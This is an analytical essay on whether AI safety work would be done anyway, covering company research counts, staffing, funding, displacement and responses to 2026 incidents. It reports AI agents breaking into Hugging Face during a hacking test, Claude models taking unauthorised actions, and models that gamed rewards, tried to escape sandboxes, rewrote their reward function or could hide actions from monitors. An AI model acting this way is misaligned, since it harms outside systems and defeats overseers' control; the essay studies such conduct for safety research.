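For the rushed and unreasonable developer, for example, halving a 50% risk removes 25 percentage points, and multiplying by the 40% probability leaves 10. Others would have done the work a fifth of the time, which leaves 8. The developer uses the results only a fifth of the time, which leaves 1.6.

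Before weighting by probability, preparing for an existential war has the lowest leverage of the four scenarios, even though nobody else would have done the work. It starts out equal in value to preparing for the rushed but reasonable developer, and is worth two and a half times as much after discounting for default effort. But a developer at war would almost never use the research, which reduces the final value to about that of the safety-case level.

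The estimates for the two rushed developers are close enough that the disagreement about the ten employees matters. If the employees could get the research used 15% of the time instead of 20%, preparing for the reasonable developer would be better. To raise that percentage, Shlegeris advises doing research that a team can use with few resources and without bothering its colleagues.

A scenario may also be neglected because it is hard to help with. One commenter on his essay, who had argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, complained that people kept planning for the 2030s. The commenter thought they did this because it was hard to come up with plans for the nearer dates. If so, a newcomer working on those dates would have few competitors but would still have to overcome the same difficulty.

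### How far to trust the estimates

AI Impacts deliberately interviewed optimists, so its interviews don't represent the views of the whole field. Bergal's impression was that MIRI's researchers expected fast progress and thought developers would have incentives to work around failures and redeploy. She also noticed that many of the optimists' reasons had little to do with their technical expertise. An economist or a sociologist may be better able than a machine-learning researcher to judge whether companies stop to repair a faulty product.

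The estimates are also loosely worded. The interviewers asked Shah how likely it was that things would go well by default, without safety research by people like them. AI Impacts' summary described his 90% as the chance that AI won't cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from "current longtermists" (people who give great weight to the far future). *Rohin Shah*, a post announcing the interview, described it as the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because an AI system could cause a great deal of harm without causing extinction, and governments could intervene even if longtermists didn't.

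Shah said afterwards that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95%. The chance of failure is four times as high at 80% as at 95%, and so is the most risk that extra work could remove. Christiano called his numbers "very made up" and said that his views varied more from day to day than they really changed over time.

Interviewing more people helps only if they don't all repeat each other. FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, asked people to answer from their own understanding of the world and avoid deferring to others. That should make the answers more independent, although the questions changed during the interviews. One question was what "we" did to prevent the catastrophe, which doesn't separate work that would have happened anyway from work that wouldn't.

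Some people who make such estimates are good forecasters. Greenblatt, who developed many of the ideas in *Ten people on the inside* with Shlegeris, came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But contests can't score counterfactual estimates such as Gleave's 60–70%.

The assumptions behind the estimates are easier to check than the estimates themselves. Shah said that learning how people had handled earlier technologies could change his mind about whether AI researchers would deal with problems by default. Christiano thought he could learn a lot from how well the relevant institutions solved comparable problems.

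## Who does safety work now

Counting the people, papers and money that go into AI safety today is easier than asking experts what would happen without them. But the counts are incomplete, because AI companies publish only part of their research and won't say how many people they employ on safety.

### What three companies published

The most detailed count of company safety research ends in July 2024, more than two years ago. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accident or misuse. They searched the companies' websites, as well as preprints with certain keywords in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They then assigned each paper to the most suitable of 11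 research areas and made a tentative forecast for each area.

| Area | Papers | Share | Forecast for company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training AI on people's judgements of its answers) | 31 | 39% | No strong reason to fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal workings) | 19 | 24% | No strong reason to fall |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | No strong reason to fall |
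| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No strong reason to fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods, such as AI with mathematical proofs of safety) | 2 | 3% | Likely to stay neglected |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Likely to stay neglected |
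| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Likely to stay neglected |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

Because companies don't publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its product more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at doing what users ask.

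A model organism of misalignment is a fairly simple AI system that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it as biologists study mice. Delaney and colleagues saw little incentive for companies to build them. News of a deceptive model could alarm the public and give governments a reason to regulate. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if the company had known about a danger in advance. And developers learn little from a simplified model about improving the real product.

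When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to say whose fault it was, so no company has much to lose by neglecting multi-agent safety. Safety by design takes too long to benefit companies. Delaney and colleagues concluded that these three areas might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported them.

That doesn't make the popular areas safe to leave to companies. The deception test is a safety evaluation, and companies have good reason to develop those because regulators increasingly want them. But a company also has reason to develop one that its own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought outside work on evaluations would be valuable however much the companies did. To check whether a deception test works, researchers also need a model organism, in this case a model they already know is deceptive.

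The figures for the smaller areas depend heavily on how single papers are classified. One paper, in which a model rewrote its own reward function, could have gone under either power-seeking or model organisms, and adding one paper to model organisms would have doubled that total. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said the search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Delaney replied that the missing papers didn't have the right keywords in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website. He didn't add them because adding papers for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

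### How the forecast has fared

Companies took up model organisms fairly soon. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to discover the objective succeeded. In June 2025, OpenAI published a study of models that became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in one narrow subject. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, might continue with it whatever its incentives, but they had made no such exception for OpenAI.

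The evidence on multi-agent safety is weaker. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed ways to keep large networks of interacting AI agents safe, but Delaney and colleagues had already noted that DeepMind was doing relevant work that their search missed. Safety by design fits the forecast better. The British government's research agency ARIA had already put £59 million into AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, so a well-funded group elsewhere may still do the work that companies neglect.

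These papers show that a weak commercial incentive was a poor reason to expect OpenAI to stay away from model organisms. They are too few to establish whether an area's share has risen. Finding that out would require repeating the 2024 search on later papers.

One possible reason is that the analysis left out the values of companies' staff and leaders, because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of research. Another is that a company has more incentive to study deception once its own models start to deceive. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on power-seeking once their systems showed it, but they didn't apply the same reasoning to model organisms.

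Delaney and colleagues' treatment of control shows how much judgement such forecasts involve. They found no papers on it, no relevant regulation and little benefit to a company's products. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why, then, control wasn't listed among the areas likely to progress slowly. The researchers had reasoned that companies would adopt it if outsiders showed that it worked, since nothing in the companies' incentives ruled it out.

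Suppose a charity funded work on model organisms in late 2024, believing there was only a 10% chance that companies would do equivalent work in time. If the chance was really 60%, the charity's expected impact was less than half of what it thought. Forecasts can also overestimate how much companies will do. Companies seemed to have no strong reason to abandon interpretability, yet Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of that work. Incentives are a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but these cases suggest that the forecast should have wide error bars even a year or two ahead.

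But they don't settle how replaceable the charity's work was, since OpenAI might have studied model organisms only because earlier work by others had made the subject respectable.

### What published research leaves out

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers a longer period with a cruder method. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, all published by the end of 2025, and had an AI model judge from the titles which were about safety. The share about safety fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

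Readers raised several objections. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke's program didn't search. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers the share of its publications that count as safety work. The most serious objection is that the companies publish hardly any of their work on making leading models more capable. Finke had expected to see at least the successful results after about six months, but the reader who raised the objection replied that companies rarely share them.

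If frontier companies publish most of their safety work and almost none of their capabilities work, safety's share of their publications will be far higher than its share of their research. In that case, we can't use the published record to determine what share of frontier research is about safety.

The share is also the wrong quantity for estimating replaceability. If a company goes from 10 safety papers out of 20 to 20 out of 80, the share falls from 50% to 25% while safety output doubles. An outside researcher then has more potential replacers, even though the company looks less interested in safety. (A falling share may still matter for other reasons, since faster capabilities work can bring the deadline closer.)

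Companies hold back some safety research too. Around 2022, according to Transformer, they began restricting what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said policy, communications and legal staff closely checked papers for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Such reviews would discourage studies of deceptive models, so a low count of published studies may mean that the company is withholding the research, that staff were unwilling to start it, or some of each. An outsider is replaceable only if the company is doing the research privately and acts on what it finds.

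Counting papers gives minor and major results equal weight, even if the list is complete. Greenblatt, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, thought it was a bad way to compare companies with outsiders. His impression was that outside research as a whole was competitive with the companies' and had probably done more for safety.

### Counting people

In March 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had an estimated 373 people working full time on safety, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The figures come from a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies declined to give staff numbers, so Olson asked the London firm Glass.ai to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

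Glass.ai counted generously, including people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. It probably also missed people whose profiles say little about their work. All the companies except xAI, which didn't reply, said the figures were too low, but none offered better ones. Anthropic said its figure of 119 materially understated the number of people working to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

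Outside the companies, about 1,000 people worked full time at organisations focused on AI safety in 2025. A little over half did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The total could be far off, because it leaves out several Chinese groups and university researchers who work on safety without calling it that, and it includes some staff at broader institutes who mostly study other subjects.

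The count that produced that figure also covers the companies, and it lists 40 people at Anthropic instead of 119. Since the counts for a single company differ threefold, the exact ratio of safety workers outside the companies to those inside is uncertain. The usual estimates put more people outside, but those inside have the largest models and far more computing power.

Many people want to work in AI safety. Applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Someone who turns down a place like this is therefore easy to replace, but an experienced researcher who could supervise three more people is much harder to replace, because a shortage of supervisors would limit how many applicants become researchers.

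### Counting money

Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave more than $205 million, or around $100 million a year, to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer. The money funded research, policy and training.

Britain spends a similar amount on a single public body. The AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and does research, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give a period, but over three years the extra money would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

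FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American equivalent, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. By November, "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan, which makes the British institute's budget almost six times as large. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

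Other governments spend less. Canada, for example, set up its own institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

A public body's budget doesn't show how much useful work it can do. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI still tests models, so counting its reports would understate its work. But when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, the accompanying documents listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. Companies also have no legal duty to listen to CAISI, which is a risk for a researcher who assumes it would do her work in her place.

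### Why today's numbers don't give default effort

Most of the people who will supply the default effort may not have started yet. If the number of technical safety researchers keeps growing at its 2010–2025 average of 21% a year, it will rise from about 600 in 2025 to about 4,000 in 2035. A public scare could bring in that many much sooner, while a collapse in AI investment could stop the growth.

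Stated plans aren't much more reliable than trends. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team within a year, so any estimate of default effort that included the promise would have been wrong. The size of the American center is just as uncertain. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

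Job advertisements give some indication of how headcounts will change. Epoch AI found that sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic in a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The companies' safety teams could still be growing quickly, but much of the new hiring is for other work.

A count of safety researchers also cannot measure displacement, which depends on how people respond to each other. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back part of its work because its progress had been disappointing. If it had instead cut back to leave the problem to the growing number of outside groups, that would have been displacement, but the count would have been the same.

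The same difficulty arises when funding grows. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the AI Security Institute. The fund has over £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If OpenAI contributed because other donors had given the remaining £21.4 million, and would otherwise have spent its money on products, displacement is about −0.26, because every £1 from the other donors brought in another 26p. If OpenAI took the money from its own safety research, displacement is zero. The announcement doesn't show how OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money.

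### Displacement in other fields

Economists have measured displacement in fields where public money goes to many similar organisations. In a 2011 study of more than 8,000 American charities, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne measured how government grants affect private donations. Donations to a charity fell by about 75% of the value of its grant, almost entirely because the charity spent less on fundraising once it had the money, while donors hardly reacted to the grant.

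A safety organisation that wins a public grant may likewise put less effort into applying to private funders. But the 75% is the charity's loss, and the cause may lose much less. If Coefficient Giving keeps the money and gives it to another safety group, displacement across the field is close to zero. The 75% figure applies better to donors who would instead spend the money on something unrelated to AI safety.

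Studies disagree even on whether government research grants displace private funding or attract more of it. In 2000 Scott Wallsten found that grants from an American programme for small technology firms replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. In 2017 Sabrina Howell compared firms that narrowly won a grant from the Department of Energy's part of the same programme with firms that narrowly missed one. An early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, apparently because it paid for a prototype that showed investors whether the technology worked. The larger grants given at a later stage had no such benefit.

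Public research funding can also increase private research spending across whole industries. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to study government-funded research in rich countries. They found that a 10% rise led private companies in the same industry to increase their own research spending by about 5%.

Howell's result probably applies best to safety methods that companies would use if they knew the methods worked. Delaney and colleagues expected control to be one of these. An outside researcher with a working prototype of such a method might have negative displacement. The defence result applies less well, because companies that build on military research can usually sell what they make, whereas few customers would pay for a better understanding of how a model might seize power.

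More money may also produce little extra research if there are too few researchers. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a significant part of increased US government research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, so the usual estimates of its benefits could be 30–50% too high. Safety research may have the same problem at senior levels. The White House's science director told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. If CAISI hires them away from company safety teams, the total amount of safety work may hardly change.

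These studies measure how organisations adjust over several years in fairly ordinary conditions, without a deadline, so they are a better guide to a slow takeoff than to a fast one.

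## How companies and governments responded to shocks

Companies and governments have to respond to a shock quickly, whereas the organisations in those grant studies had years to adjust. Nobody chooses when a shock comes, so if safety effort rises soon afterwards, the shock is a plausible cause. But the effort may have begun before the shock. It may also have depended on earlier work by safety advocates, in which case we can't infer from it what would have happened without them.

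### 2023: alarm without an accident

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It did little visible harm, but it showed millions of people what language models could do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months, but no laboratory did.

Governments did more. In April Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, and in July seven American companies made voluntary promises to the White House on testing and security. At the end of October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The same week, at a summit in Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain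 and the United States also announced the first government AI safety institutes.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes eleven months after ChatGPT's release, without a disaster to prompt them. This is fairly good evidence that governments take an interest in AI risk once the public does, but weaker evidence that they would have known what to do about it without experienced safety researchers. Paul Christiano later led AI safety at the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, his co-author on the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a safety method, became research director of the British one. Christiano's research centre had already begun building a team to test whether models could gather resources and copy themselves, and OpenAI let that team examine GPT-4 before its release. Without such people, the institutes would probably have hired academics and security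 engineers, who would have needed time to work out what to test for.

Binding law took longer. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Those duties took effect in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

### 2025: the attention fades

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. That week Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on national security and crime. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

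Both governments changed course because they worried about losing business to other countries, and the new American administration also wanted fewer rules. No AI accident prompted the change. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave them another reason to worry by releasing a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. A shock can therefore reduce safety effort if people take it as a sign that they are falling behind.

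The organisations lasted longer than the order. The American reporting rules in place in 2023 no longer applied two years later, but Britain was still testing models. In August 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Two cases are very few, but they suggest giving more weight, when predicting what will last, to a standing body with staff than to an order that the next president can cancel.

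### July 2026: agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

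Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training. On 18 August the company said it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, models heading for release learn by trial and error. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

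Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes three incidents that the company had disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems because an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment. The British institute reported the Mythos 5 case five days after that disclosure. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal ones. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company also paused some training, although it had previously said that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

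Employees put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. An outside charity had asked for a pause in 2023 without success.

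Both companies stopped work again in the autumn:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models heading for release | Two weeks | August, though its largest planned run waited until the 28th |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Tests resumed by 31 August |
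| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI lost from the first pause. The company said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* treats the pause as evidence that the alarm was real, since a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it stop training. But it promises to admit being wrong if OpenAI turns out to have had to rearrange its chips anyway.

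### Some of the response came before the shock

The clearest sign of a company changing its priorities is Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work. Nolan reports that the transfers started in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced them on 31 August, in the same post as its new safeguards. Public attention to the attack therefore can't explain why the transfers began, though it may have helped keep the engineers in security work.

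ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese account of the same post, reports that Anthropic had already seen signs of reward hacking in February while training Claude Mythos Preview. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic threw away three days of training and went back to an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its live training environments for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10% had faults, such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating.

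This is close to what Shah expected in 2019. But the incidents that came to light in the summer involved related behaviour, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on such repairs.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI companies probably wasn't a consequence of the events of July either. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

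The state laws are older still. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in 2025 that takes effect in January 2027. California's effort dates back at least to early 2024, when a state senator introduced a stricter bill that the governor later vetoed. Encode, an advocacy group that also helped organise the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, co-sponsored that bill.

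Attributing all this activity to the shock would overestimate how strongly institutions react to accidents. This mistake matters less for replaceability than it might seem, because work that a company would do without any accident is also default effort. It matters more to someone who hopes to use the next accident to change policy.

### Whether the effort lasted

OpenAI's first repairs held for about three weeks after it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed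 these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access before resuming training. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, disclosed flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches.

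Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a release is a larger sacrifice than losing two weeks of training, so it is better evidence that the alarm had changed decisions.

The effort grew at Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January. Dozens of technical staff had already transferred to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Most of the first group came from research teams,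 so they aren't just the same 150 product engineers. It is less clear whether those engineers are still working on security.

Amodei's reasons for caution also went beyond the summer's accidents. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. The first concern Amodei gave was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly the summer.

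Some observers doubt that the delay means much. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either the original date or the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the company released new models in September and November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

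Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that the company calling for restraint is currently ahead of its competitors. His objection shows why an outside researcher can't rely much on Anthropic's safety work when she decides what to leave to the companies, because a company with shareholders may change its plans and she may not find out. It doesn't show that the safety work is fake.

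### What governments added

The American government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack. The companies that signed it accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Three days earlier, Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

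Other official steps were also voluntary or preliminary. CNA reports that by the end of August the administration had settled the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests, and European regulators were in talks with both companies. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the accord advocates steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, which was to begin working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. He proposes that Congress require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a way to control the overall pace. Under his proposal, regulators could block a release or even a training run. These measures were still proposals on 30 November, twenty weeks after the attack.

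Voluntary action falls short of what the companies themselves think necessary. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, it wants the law to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. The race models suggest why a company might not go further alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he thinks even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, so other companies could match Anthropic and still be unsafe.

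### Which work the attention paid for

Most of the new effort went into stopping agents from escaping and detecting their attempts. OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the model can carry it out. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists further changes: stronger isolation for risky tests, no outbound internet traffic from computing clusters by default, fewer accounts with access to model weights, and new rules for outside testers. By late November, Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

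Delaney and colleagues would have classed much of this as control, so their forecast of some increase in control work was right. A researcher who built a general-purpose monitor for agents in 2024 was probably about two years ahead of the companies. At the 5% annual risk assumed earlier, her head start was worth about a tenth of the monitor's full value. Her work may have been worth more than that if the companies learned from her design.

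The companies also studied why the models misbehaved. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model had cheated or could have cheated. ITmedia reports that in simulations, the trained model tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal systems and rewrite its own reward function. Before this training, the same model behaved less dangerously. Anthropic concluded that a lot of reward hacking during training can make a model more willing to take harmful steps to finish a task. This is research on model organisms of misalignment, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

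But it studies the failure that had just embarrassed the industry. Redwood described OpenAI's agents as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme, and Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. A company that has seen such behaviour has good reason to look for agents that cheat on tests, but less reason to look for a model that behaves well for years because it expects to have more power later. The new monitors would catch such a model only if it misbehaved while being monitored, so the case for the deception test is largely unchanged.

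Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. He also wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of each company deciding for itself when to slow down.

International agreements are another gap. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, says there is little work on designing a treaty between America and China. The two countries would also need technology to check that neither is secretly training a larger model than the treaty allows, which Hashim thinks is possible but hard to design. Some firms are working on it, but an AI company gains little from paying for it, and the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't make the need for this technology obvious to people who aren't already thinking about treaties.

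The attention that follows a shock can also help people who already have a cause to promote. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for $100 million and for help building cyber defences with open and closed models. His company benefits when open models become more popular. Judging by the reply to him in the same post, the economist Tyler Cowen found it reassuring that the attack had done so little damage.

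### Would they have responded without the advocates?

One way to read 2026 is that institutions respond when they have to. Two rival companies stopped profitable work, transferred staff and invited outsiders in, and even a government opposed to regulation negotiated an accord. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* draws some comfort from this. Its author has come to accept that most people won't believe in an obvious problem until it happens, but expects them to pay attention once it does. On this reading, much work on containment is replaceable wherever AI gives a few survivable warnings first. (The author adds that a real superintelligence would try to avoid giving any.)

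The other reading is that the response came late. People had warned for years that AI agents might break out of their tests, and one source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI tightened its monitoring only after its agents had attacked somebody else. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but hoped the companies would act "proactively" next time.

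The responses also depended partly on who was available to help. METR and Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents within weeks because people worried about AI takeover had built those organisations years earlier. The British institute, which reported the Mythos 5 incident, drew some of its leading researchers from the AI safety field. Guidelight and Encode were behind the employees' letter, and campaigners had been arguing for a slowdown long before any company endorsed one. Without all these people, OpenAI would surely still have tightened its security, but it is much more doubtful that it would have published an independent account of its agents' reasoning.

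Amodei describes how one company's safety practices could spread to others through hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. If so, displacement is negative for whoever introduced the practice, because their work leads others to do more. thezvi likes this dynamic but suspects that some recruits name the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals.

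We can't settle the dispute from this one sequence of events, because it was likely under both readings. Suppose we start out thinking the two readings equally likely. The chance of something like the 2026 response was perhaps 90% if institutions respond unaided, and perhaps 80% if they need advocates to do preparatory work, since advocates had in fact done it. Seeing the response should then raise our probability for the first reading from 50% to 53%.

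A similar accident at a company with hardly any safety advocates, in a country with no safety institute, would be more informative. The closest case so far is Meta, which according to ITPro had an incident involving the same outside testing firm as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Meta employees also signed the letter, and Meta's managers could see what the other companies were doing. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* congratulates the veteran campaigner Eliezer Yudkowsky on the letter, but concedes that it might have happened without his endorsement and that "we'll never know".

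The history matters less for choosing a project now than for judging what the safety movement has achieved. METR, the institutes and the state laws already exist, so someone choosing a project can count them as part of the default effort, whoever deserves the credit. On both readings, she should therefore leave ordinary sandbox security to the companies. The readings differ on failures that nobody has prepared for. She can leave those too if institutions manage without help, but otherwise someone has to have the test ready before the failure happens.

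She doesn't need to decide which reading is right. Suppose that, for a problem like concealed ambition, the chance that others would do the work in time is 90% on the first reading and 30% on the second. If she thinks the readings are equally likely, there is a 40% chance that nobody else will do it in time. Her project then keeps 40% of its value, compared with 10% if she had fully trusted the first reading.

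### The same response with less time

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. Independent reports followed about six weeks after the attack, and the accord came after eleven weeks. After twenty weeks, there was still no federal law of the kind Amodei wants. Responses in the earlier cases were slower. The first AI safety institutes came eleven months after ChatGPT, and the European duties came almost three years after it.

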